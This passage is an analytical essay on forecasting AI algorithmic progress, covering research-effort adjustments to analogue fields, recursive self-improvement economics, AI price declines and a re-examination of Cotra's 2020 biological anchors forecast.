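4. Multiply. Efficiency in AI grows at 2.4 × 0.833, or 2.0 a year, which is a halving time of about 4 months.

If effort in the older field had instead grown 30% a year, its r would be 0.88 and the halving time would be 11 months. Over five years, halving every 4 months gives about a 30,000-fold gain, while halving every 11 months gives about a 44-fold gain. Both growth rates are plausible for a small field that began with a few enthusiasts. The missing data on effort therefore matter more here than the well-documented chess ratings.

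The same calculation for all four analogues shows how much depends on that record.

| Field | Halving time | r if effort grew 10% a year | Adjusted halving time | r if effort grew 30% a year | Adjusted halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 13 months | 6.7 | 1.5 months | 2.4 | 4.1 months |
| Image recognition | 16 months | 5.5 | 1.8 months | 2.0 | 5.0 months |
| Chess | 36 months | 2.4 | 4.1 months | 0.9 | 11 months |
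| SAT competitions | 120 months | 0.7 | 14 months | 0.3 | 38 months |

Applying the same effort growth to every field changes all the halving times by the same proportion, so the ninefold spread between integer programming and SAT remains. The spread would disappear if effort had grown much faster in the fields that progressed faster. For example, if effort grew 31% a year in integer programming and 3% a year in SAT solving, both fields would have an r of 2.3 and an adjusted halving time of 4.3 months. Counting authors, developers and contest entrants could test this. Differences in effort probably explain part of the spread, since integer programming has had more commercial backing, but it is unclear whether they explain most of it.

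The forecaster also has to count the same inputs for chess and AI. The 4-month figure for chess compares only labour, but AI laboratories also spend heavily on experiments. If a third of AI research effort is labour, growing 2.3-fold a year, and two-thirds is computation, growing 3.3-fold, total effort grows 2.9-fold a year. Chess programmers had faster machines each year too. If their computing power grew 38% a year, as it did for the programs they wrote, and the same shares apply, their effort grew 28% a year instead of 10%. The adjusted halving time for AI is then 8 months. Leaving computers out of the chess record would have made AI's advantage look about twice as large.

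Computing power is the only input with a record in several fields, so a forecaster could use it alone as a rough measure of effort. To adjust for it, the forecaster would multiply each field's halving time by the doubling time of computing power for language models (6 months) and divide by the field's own (26 months for chess and 53 for solvers). Chess's halving time then falls from 36 months to 8. Koch and colleagues' figures fall from 40 months to 4.5 for integer programming and from 72 to 8 for linear programming. Image recognition stays near 16 months because its computing power already grew about as fast as frontier AI's. It goes from the fastest of these records to the slowest, so the adjustment can change the order of the analogues as well as their values. But faster machines aren't the same as more experiments, and this measure leaves out the people doing the research.

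### Estimates of r

Forecasters also care about r because a value above 1 would let each improvement speed up the next if AI systems took over all AI research and computation stayed fixed. Most researchers who try to estimate r for AI have this possibility in mind.

Published estimates of r for AI software are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The newsletter defines r slightly differently, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions agree when effort grows at a constant percentage rate, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort.

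An r of 1 can't apply to all four analogues. For integer programming to halve its computation every 13 months with an r of 1, effort would have had to grow 90% a year. Over the 21 years of the series, that is a 680,000-fold increase, enough to turn one developer into a workforce larger than almost any company's. The r for integer programming must have been well above 1, unless its record greatly exaggerates progress. For SAT, an r of 1 requires effort to have grown only 7% a year, which is easy to believe. Fields probably differ in r as well as in effort, so a forecaster who borrows one field's r for AI still has to choose a reference class.

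Using AI's own r avoids that choice but requires good data on AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes a threefold annual gain from Ho and colleagues and divides it by the growth in effort, also about threefold a year, to get an r of 1. Ideally, the effort measure would weight staff, experimental computation and the computation that runs AI researchers by their shares of spending. Laboratories don't publish those shares, so the paper assumes a growth rate for total effort.

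Estimates of the numerator of r vary widely. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson pointed out in 2025 that existing estimates of r rely on the threefold figure, which covers only the main training run. Using Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year for all training would roughly double r. But crediting scale-dependent gains to research makes r too high, and according to Epoch AI's newsletter, no known model of AI research explicitly corrects for this.

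The denominator is hardly better, because total staff includes sales and support teams, and headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as an experienced researcher. A laboratory that doubles its staff by hiring from competitors hasn't added anyone to the field, although the resulting algorithms may spread to everyone. According to Epoch AI's summary of their November 2025 article, Ho and Parker Whitfill conclude that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments would now help more than further argument.

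### Harder ideas, duplicated work and scarce experiments

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) are the usual source for the view that ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that they studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress needed ever-increasing research effort. In the model, this means β is above zero. The 36-month field in the example, with effort growing 10% a year, needs 17 times its original effort after 30 years to keep the same rate of progress.

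This finding limits the investment argument, because much of AI's larger effort may go into keeping progress steady. But a forecaster who has calculated r from a field's record has already allowed for harder ideas, since β is part of r. Lengthening the halving time as well would count the effect twice. A further adjustment makes sense only if ideas are running out faster in AI than they did in the older field, or if AI algorithms are nearing a limit.

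Duplicated work affects r through λ, but it also has a separate effect just after effort starts growing faster. The 4-month result applies only once efficiency is growing at its new steady rate. If effort growth in the 36-month field suddenly jumps from 10% a year to 2.3-fold a year, how quickly efficiency growth speeds up depends on λ, even though r is 2.4 in both columns.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
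|---|---|---|
| Time until progress reaches half its new rate | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| Gain in the first five years | 167x | 17x |

A halving time of 4.1 months from the start would give a gain of about 24,000-fold over the same five years. Frontier laboratories have been growing quickly since at least 2022, so they are already partway along this path. Still, a forecaster who switches immediately to the adjusted rate could overstate the gain by a factor of a hundred or more.

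The growth in staff also can't continue for long. A laboratory of 5,000 people growing 2.3-fold a year would have more than 320,000 after five years. Hyperdimensional expects AI systems to supply "workforces" of this size. That would keep effort growing, but many copies of the same model may be more likely than human colleagues to try the same ideas. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

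Experiments may be the tighter limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts growth in the total stock of AI chips at about 3.3-fold a year and growth in training computation at four- to fivefold. If researchers have to test new ideas at full scale, the number of tests they can run falls by 18% to 34% a year, despite the spending. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers of solvers and chess programs could test new versions on ordinary machines, so this constraint probably affected them much less.

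No one knows how far extra people, or AI systems doing their work, can make up for scarce experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but their results were inconclusive. If labour and computation are each nearly useless without the other, the slower-growing input limits progress. That may currently be labour, because staff has grown two- to threefold a year and chips 3.3-fold. If AI systems make labour abundant, computation will be the limiting input instead.

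### When AI does the research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, asks when AI's contribution to its own development would keep progress accelerating without any growth in human staff or computation. The paper multiplies three quantities:

1. The returns to research effort, r, which it sets at 1.
2. The response of AI capability to better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
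3. The response of research effort to more capable AI. From reported gains in engineers' productivity, the paper estimates that each extra point on the index has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

With these figures, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a factor of about 1.5. Research effort would have to double for the acceleration to sustain itself, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. The paper concludes that the feedback is currently too weak but appears to be getting stronger.

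That conclusion depends on r, which in turn depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If effort triples each year, the paper's formula gives the following thresholds.

| Algorithmic gain per year | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5x (frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3x (the paper's value) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x (Ho's guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

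At Ho's rate, the current 9% would already be above the threshold. This doesn't show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because the 9% is as uncertain as the rest of the calibration. In a note on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). They add that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

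Feedback can also have a large effect without sustaining itself. In the paper's central case, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.585% through better AI researchers, which leads to 0.585 times that, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.585), or 2.4%. If the 9% figure held and training computation stayed fixed, the long-run halving time would be less than half of what human effort alone would produce. None of the four analogues includes this effect, and the adjusted figures also omit it because they count only human staff.

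The weak point is the evidence on how much AI helps. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for its own staff. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code don't measure research output. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which collaborators merged a very-high-effort contribution to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

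AI agents may also be taking the easiest improvements first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, starting from the common observation that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If that is all agents do, they would produce a burst of progress rather than a lasting increase in its rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how such a burst would end. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each take 50 units of computation, and AI cuts the computation needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles.

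Direct tests of AI on research work have given mixed results. Models generally beat people on well-defined optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered the question of whether AI can automate AI research yet with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In November it tested six models, including two that lead its capability index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. AI's contribution is a reason to expect faster progress than the older fields suggest, but it is too poorly measured to be used to estimate a new halving time.

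### Falling prices

A comparison of prices seems to support the claim that AI is unlike anything before it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise an Epoch AI study of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering a question on a hard science test to the same standard fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in just under 18 months.

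Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (2026), a Portuguese news report on the full study, lists the yearly price declines for the other technologies. These declines can be converted to halving times the same way algorithmic gains can.

| Technology | Period | Price fall per year | Halving time of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05x | 171 months |
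| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16x | 56 months |
| Computation | 1940–2001 | 1.51x | 20 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84x | 14 months |
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | From 2023 | 13x | 3.2 months |

When Roodman and Bye say AI's price is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, they are comparing these compound rates, which means AI's price halves in about a quarter of the time.

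The AI series covers much less time than the others and follows each capability from the moment a model first reaches it, which is when prices fall fastest. The average cost falls 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later. The later rate is still a 4.7-fold drop per year, much faster than DNA sequencing's, so the age of the products explains only part of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* (2026) notes that the computation series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973. Different end dates might change those two rates, but probably not enough to bring them close to AI's.

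The larger problem for forecasting algorithmic progress is that prices reflect more than algorithms. They cover the cost of running a model, not of training it, and they also fall when chips improve, when companies distil large models into small ones, and when sellers cut their profit margins or accept losses to win customers. Removing a 1.5-fold yearly gain from better chips would lower the 13-fold figure to 8.7-fold, but nobody knows how much to adjust for margins and subsidies. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* reduces this problem by using open models, which any company can run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The paper stresses that price cuts from competition stop once prices reach the competitive level, while technical progress can continue.

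Estimates that measure price in other ways vary widely. *The Price of Progress*, which put the technical part at about threefold a year, cites earlier figures of 10- to 1,000-fold for the price of a unit of text at a fixed level of performance. For the cost of a correct answer, it cites 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Since two tests in the same subject can differ this much, the gap between AI and DNA sequencing is much less precise than the comparison suggests.

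Prices can also fall while research becomes more expensive. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* (2026) cites separate Epoch AI research finding that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A forecaster can use the price series to see how quickly an existing capability becomes affordable, but not whether investment caused the decline, because the series doesn't record research effort.

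The table offers some weak evidence that heavy investment doesn't guarantee fast progress. Electricity and batteries both attracted enormous sums over many decades, yet their prices fell slowly. However, physical materials limit how cheap they can get, and that limit doesn't apply to software.

### Whether to adjust, widen or discard

The forecaster can respond to the investment argument in three ways: adjust the analogues for research effort, keep them but widen the range they imply, or discard them and rely on direct estimates.

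Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* starts with the rate of progress in computer vision, equivalent to a halving time of 9 months, with an 80% interval of about 5 to 15 months. It then multiplies that rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", a probability distribution for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI might be. The multiplier's values came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. If the multiplier had an 80% range from half to double, the interval would widen to about 4 to 22 months. This design usefully separates the historical data from beliefs about its relevance, so a critic can dispute the multiplier without disputing the data.

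A similar calculation for the four analogues shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the forecaster's 80% ranges for annual growth in effort are 5% to 30% in the older fields and two- to threefold in frontier AI. The analogues' centre then moves from 31 months to 4, and their already wide predictive interval widens further. The table combines each version of the analogues with the 8-month direct estimate, using the cautious log standard deviation of 0.8. The row for widening doubles the analogues' log standard deviation.

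| Response | Centre of the analogues | Combined halving time | 80% interval | Median five-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use them as they are | 31 months | 12.6 months | 5 to 29 months | 27x |
| Widen only | 31 months | 9.3 months | 3.5 to 24 months | 87x |
| Discard | None | 8 months | 2.9 to 22 months | 181x |
| Adjust for effort | 4 months | 6.6 months | 2.8 to 16 months | 525x |

The adjustment moves the analogues' centre nearly eightfold but changes the combined halving time by only about a factor of two. It also moves the analogues from suggesting slower progress than the direct estimate from language model data to suggesting faster progress. Someone who discards the older fields because of the investment argument has not applied it fully, since the argument taken at face value makes those fields evidence for very fast progress.

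The full adjustment is also open to doubt because it assumes that AI shares the older fields' r, that effort has grown long enough for progress to reach its steady rate, and that nothing else, such as experiments, limits progress. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and if the last two are, the true halving time is longer than the adjusted one. The growth of effort in the older fields is also a guess. Unless someone has reconstructed that growth for a particular field, widening the analogues is more defensible, perhaps with a modest shift towards faster progress. Discarding them gives nearly the same forecast as widening them, but removes the only evidence from outside AI's short and disputed record.

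The production function may be more useful for adjusting AI's own record. Direct estimates already reflect the investment AI companies made in the period they cover, so a forecaster who trusts them doesn't need to raise them to account for AI's high funding. But the forecast does depend on whether research effort keeps growing as fast. If an 8-month halving time reflects effort growing 2.3-fold a year, and growth later slows to 30% a year, the same formula gives a halving time of 25 months once progress settles at its new rate. This calculation assumes that r stays the same within one field, but not that AI resembles chess or integer programming. Growing contributions from AI systems that do research could offset the slowdown, in which case staff numbers alone would no longer measure effort.

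## Testing the methods on the 2020 biological anchors forecast

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted a draft forecast of when AI might transform the world. She knew of no estimate of algorithmic progress for language models, so she used a rate based on image recognition and optimisation solvers. Researchers have since published direct estimates, so a forecaster can now check that rate and test whether pooling the analogues or using a wide prior would have done better with the same evidence.

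### Where algorithmic progress entered

Interviewed by Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model estimates when a project could afford the computation to train such a system:

1. Estimate how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020.
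2. Reduce that number each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Estimate how many operations the largest project could buy each year, given chip prices and willingness to spend.
4. Calculate the probability, year by year, that the project could buy enough.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the same calculation in terms of effective compute.

For the first step, Cotra used six "biological anchors", comparisons with the human brain, the genome and evolution. Three of them assume a neural network roughly the size of the brain or somewhat larger, and differ in the length of the tasks it has to learn. Her estimates of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of the probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

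*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that, with Cotra's best guesses, the model gave a 46% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her 2020 results gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI and a roughly 15% chance of it by 2036. The 2036 figure mattered more to Open Philanthropy. Cotra told Filan that the main question for its funding was whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within 10 to 20 years, and her result supported what it was already doing.

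### From 16 months to two years or more

Cotra started from the halving times of 16 months for image recognition and 13 months for integer programming, and from Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months for Grace's survey. She then lengthened these estimates, mainly because nobody can yet optimise directly for a transformative system. She also suggested that such a system might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, before the total compute it required fell by half.

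Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the model's other three main components, and she wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she also warned that the draft's numbers were "very much in flux".

Her report gives each anchor its own halving time, along with a limit on how far algorithms could ever reduce the computation needed.

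| Anchor | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Halving time | Total reduction allowed by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 42 months | About 100x |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10^31 | 36 months | About 100x |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 36 months | About 1,000x |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 24 months | About 1,000x |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10^38 | 24 months | About 10,000x |
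| Evolution | 10^41 | 24 months | About 100,000x |

Cotra reasoned that if training a transformative system already took fairly little computation, better algorithms would have less waste left to remove. The anchor that requires the least computation therefore has the slowest algorithmic progress and one of the lowest limits on that progress.

These halving times mean gains of 1.2x to 1.4x a year. Later discussions use a summary figure of 1.3x, equivalent to a halving time of 32 months. Hadshar estimated the adjustment at a factor of about 1.7 by guessing that Cotra's fastest halving time was 14 months before she lengthened it to 24.

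### The comparison with later estimates

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *Biological Anchors* and again in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He credits Cotra with predicting that AI would improve mainly through growth in computation, and attributes her late date mostly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. He compares her rate of 1.3x a year with Epoch AI's estimate of 3x. Over five years, 1.3x a year compounds to 3.7-fold and 3x to 243-fold, so this input alone creates a gap of about 65-fold.

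Epoch AI's figure is close to the 8-month estimate by Ho and colleagues. All six of Cotra's halving times are longer than 22 months, the upper end of that study's 90% interval. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) converts the same study's estimate to a gain of 2.5x to 2.8x a year, which would make the five-year gap 26-fold to 46-fold.

Alexander also writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, when it actually grew 10.7x. The 3.6x is probably a slip, because the essay gives the same figure for Epoch AI's estimate of growth in physical computation alone. Multiplying that by the threefold algorithmic gain gives roughly 10.7x. Cotra's inputs for 2025 onwards imply slower growth, of 2.1x to 2.5x a year including her algorithmic gains. According to Hadshar, she assumed that spending on the largest training run and computation per dollar would each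 double every 2.5 years. She expected spending to rise faster than that before 2025.

Alexander took his comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 updated a model by Tom Davidson. Davidson had kept Cotra's method for estimating the computation that advanced AI would need, and added the effect of AI systems speeding up research. His model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040, with effective compute growing about 2.5x a year. Crox replaced that growth rate with about 12x, from slightly different Epoch AI figures, and the predicted date moved to late 2034.

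Crox got to about 2030 only by also cutting the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, after judging that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Alexander's essay attributes the whole shift to Epoch AI's numbers, and so overstates how much of the error came from growth rates.

### Re-running the forecast

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the algorithmic rate from the rest of the model. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, and Alexander puts Cotra's central requirement twelve orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap by 2050 requires growth of about 2.5x a year. Dividing by 1.3 for algorithmic progress leaves 1.9x for physical computation. The last column of the table holds that 1.9x fixed, varies only the algorithmic rate, and omits Cotra's limits.

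| Source of the rate | Halving time | Gain over five years | Year the distance is crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 32 months | 3.7x | 2050 |
| Four-analogue example, average of logarithms | 31 months | 3.9x | 2050 |
| Integer programming, image recognition and chess, average of logarithms | 20 months | 8.4x | 2046 |
| The same three, 80% predictive interval | 6 to 63 months | 1.9x to 960x | 2034 to 2055 |
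| Image recognition alone | 16 months | 13x | 2044 |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 7.6 months | 243x | 2036 |

Using the image recognition halving time without lengthening it gives 1.7x a year, which is closer than Cotra's 1.3x to the later estimate of 3x but still far below it. Over five years, Cotra's rate produces 1.9 halvings, the image recognition rate 3.75, and the later estimate 7.9. Her adjustment therefore accounts for slightly less than a third of the six-halving gap between her rate and the later estimate, and the choice of analogue accounts for the rest.

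An online essay, *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, applied the 16-month figure directly to machine learning as a whole. It calculated a gain of about 160-fold by the end of the decade and gave 100-fold to 1,000-fold as a reasonable range, though the writer reported being less confident in a later note. Even a 1,000-fold gain in ten years is only a doubling each year, whereas a threefold yearly gain would compound to about 59,000-fold.

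Averaging more fields wouldn't have helped. The geometric mean in the four-analogue example is 31 months, almost exactly Cotra's rate, without any adjustment for the difficulty of a transformative task. Someone who read Grace's survey more closely than Cotra did, and included the SAT contests, could still have reached the same answer.

The predictive interval does better because it reflects the disagreement between the fields. Its range of 6 to 63 months includes the later estimate of 8 months. The underlying distribution gives roughly a 14% chance of a halving time of 8 months or less, so a forecaster using it in 2020 would have considered the later result surprising but possible. It also gives a 74% chance of a halving time shorter than Cotra's 32 months, so her rate was well inside the range but on the slow side.

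Cotra's limits on total algorithmic improvement complicate this result. The central requirement is close to the anchor for medium tasks, where she let algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor of a thousand at most. Physical computation then has to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes until about 2052 at 1.9x a year. Every halving time in the table that is short enough to reach the limit before then gives the same date. A faster rate would have raised the chance of transformative AI in the 2020s and 2030s, but would hardly have moved the year for this anchor unless Cotra had also raised the limit. Six years of threefold annual gains multiply to 729-fold, which is most of the thousandfold improvement she allowed that anchor for the rest of the century.

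Keeping Cotra's 1.3x for algorithms but using Epoch AI's 3.6x for physical computation would bring the date forward to 2038, nearly as much as correcting the algorithmic rate does. Alexander thinks she was roughly right about spending and chip prices, which may be true for the first few years. Her long-run growth rates were lower because she expected spending to slow as it approached the limits of what an economy could afford.

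### Explanations for the slow rate

What the studies counted explains the gap more convincingly than the easy AlexNet target, which Alexander blames. Target difficulty made little difference over most of the range in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations. Hernandez and Brown's figure excludes gains from better data, whereas the estimate by Ho and colleagues includes them. Cotra needed the broader rate because better data would also make a transformative system cheaper to train.

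Hernandez and Brown's paper also included a 6-month halving time for machine translation, a closer analogue because it came from neural networks that process language. That record is too short to rely on alone, but adding it to the three analogues would have lowered their geometric mean from 20 months to 15.

Cotra's adjustments all assumed slower progress. She could have cited the omission of data, the translation result and the rapid growth of investment in AI as reasons for a shorter halving time. Dividing 16 months by Hadshar's factor of 1.7, instead of multiplying, gives a halving time of 9.4 months (progress of 2.4x a year) and a crossing date of 2038. This doesn't make her choice unreasonable. Grace had warned that published records tend to exaggerate progress, and Cotra said that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way. But considering only the reasons for a slower rate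 biases a forecast, and wider error bars don't correct that.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a different criticism, which Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made two years after the forecast. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of chip prices. Cotra spread the computation needed over 22 orders of magnitude but gave each anchor only one halving time for algorithmic progress. Replacing it with the three-analogue distribution would have put about a 10% chance on a halving time of 6 months or less and, if the limits were relaxed as well, on a crossing date of 2034 or sooner.

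Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis could have shown how much the forecast depended on this input. Readers could already do an informal one, because Cotra published her spreadsheet. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing each value in it with one he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. One critic replied that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, people may be choosing inputs to match dates they already believe. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions.

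### Pressure towards a moderate answer

That criticism extends to Cotra. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that social pressure had more or less settled her conclusion in advance, though she didn't intend to deceive anyone. If so, a correct algorithmic rate would have made no difference, because she would have changed another input until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose the algorithmic rate, since Hernandez and Brown had written the only real study of it.

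His reply is only partly convincing. Cotra had one main study, but she chose the size and direction of the adjustment, the limits and the weights on the anchors. The commenter also pointed to her 2022 update, which moved her median earlier, to 2040. She made about five changes that shortened her forecast, and none simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so she could evidently get an earlier date in other ways. She attributed the changes largely to further thought and discussion rather than events in the world, which is consistent with either social influence or ordinary reflection.

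In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, provides firmer evidence of a cautious habit. He writes that both of them tend to adjust "in a conservative direction, for generic 'burden of proof' reasons", and that he does so more than she does. He is describing their overall timelines, not the algorithmic input, but a forecaster can apply this kind of caution twice, first to the inputs and again to the final judgement.

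Karnofsky was answering Yudkowsky, who had noticed that a 2020 forecast with a median of 2050 fits "Platt's Law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put powerful AI thirty years away. Karnofsky disputed how well past forecasts fit the rule, and noted that people had drawn medians of 15 years or less from the same report. He also valued the model mainly as a soft upper bound on the date, because someone might find a way to build powerful AI with less compute than Cotra estimated. Assuming too slow a rate of algorithmic progress is a smaller problem for an upper bound than for a median, because the bound still holds but is later than necessary.

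Another critic objected to Alexander's remark that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the plausible one in the middle. The critic argued that averaging removes random error, but if the procedure that produced the extreme anchors is unsound, nobody should trust it for the middle one either. This objection is also relevant to the four-analogue average, which agrees with Cotra's rate only because the very slow SAT figure offsets two fast fields.

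### The tournament forecasters

Asking more forecasters might have corrected one person's bias. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. One question asked how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet by 2024 and by 2030. About 30 superforecasters answered it, and Hadshar calculates that their median forecasts imply a halving time of 1.6 years, or 19 months.

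This was faster than any of Cotra's rates, although the superforecasters were more conservative than she was on chip prices and spending. But the questions weren't equivalent, because the superforecasters were predicting progress on image recognition, with no allowance for the difference between that and a transformative system. When Hadshar applied the estimated adjustment of 1.7, their halving time became 2.7 years, which is within Cotra's range.

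The superforecasters' 19 months is slightly slower than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured on the same benchmark. Some teams expected past rates to continue, but others argued that very high growth rates tend to fall, that there might be a hard limit on how little computation a good classifier needs, or that researchers had turned to building large models instead of efficient ones. In December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, Epoch AI published Erdil and Besiroglu's 9-month estimate for image recognition. The two studies measure progress differently, so this doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong, but they were as exposed as Cotra to the limits of a single record.

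The superforecasters' other inputs changed the final forecast more. Putting their medians into Cotra's model pushes its forecast for transformative AI back to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, while she expected it to double every 2.5. They predicted that the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, a forecast that Hadshar reported in 2023 was already inaccurate. Changing their algorithmic rate by the factor of 1.7 barely affected the output. How much the analogues matter therefore depends on the rest of the model.

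### The measurement used to judge the forecast

The size of Cotra's error depends on how fast algorithms improved, which is disputed. The study that held data and model size fixed found an improvement of only 1.6x a year, which would make the five-year gap about threefold. Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year would make it about 27,000-fold. If Whitfill's most extreme reading is right and the true halving time was more than six years, Cotra's rate was too fast.

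The 8-month estimate also covers 2012 to 2023, so most of the progress it measures had happened before Cotra finished her draft. Comparing the analogues with this estimate tests whether they could have revealed a rate that nobody had yet measured, which differs slightly from predicting the next five years. Nobody has yet observed the date that her model was built to forecast. Alexander supports the corrected version by noting that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but current opinion may be wrong.

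Hindsight affects the re-run too. People returned to this forecast because its date had come to look wrong, and readers judge the predictive interval already knowing which value it has to contain. The interval did contain the later estimate, but so would a range of one month to fifty years. A single success can't distinguish a well-calibrated 80% interval, which misses one time in five, from a needlessly wide one, which hardly ever misses.
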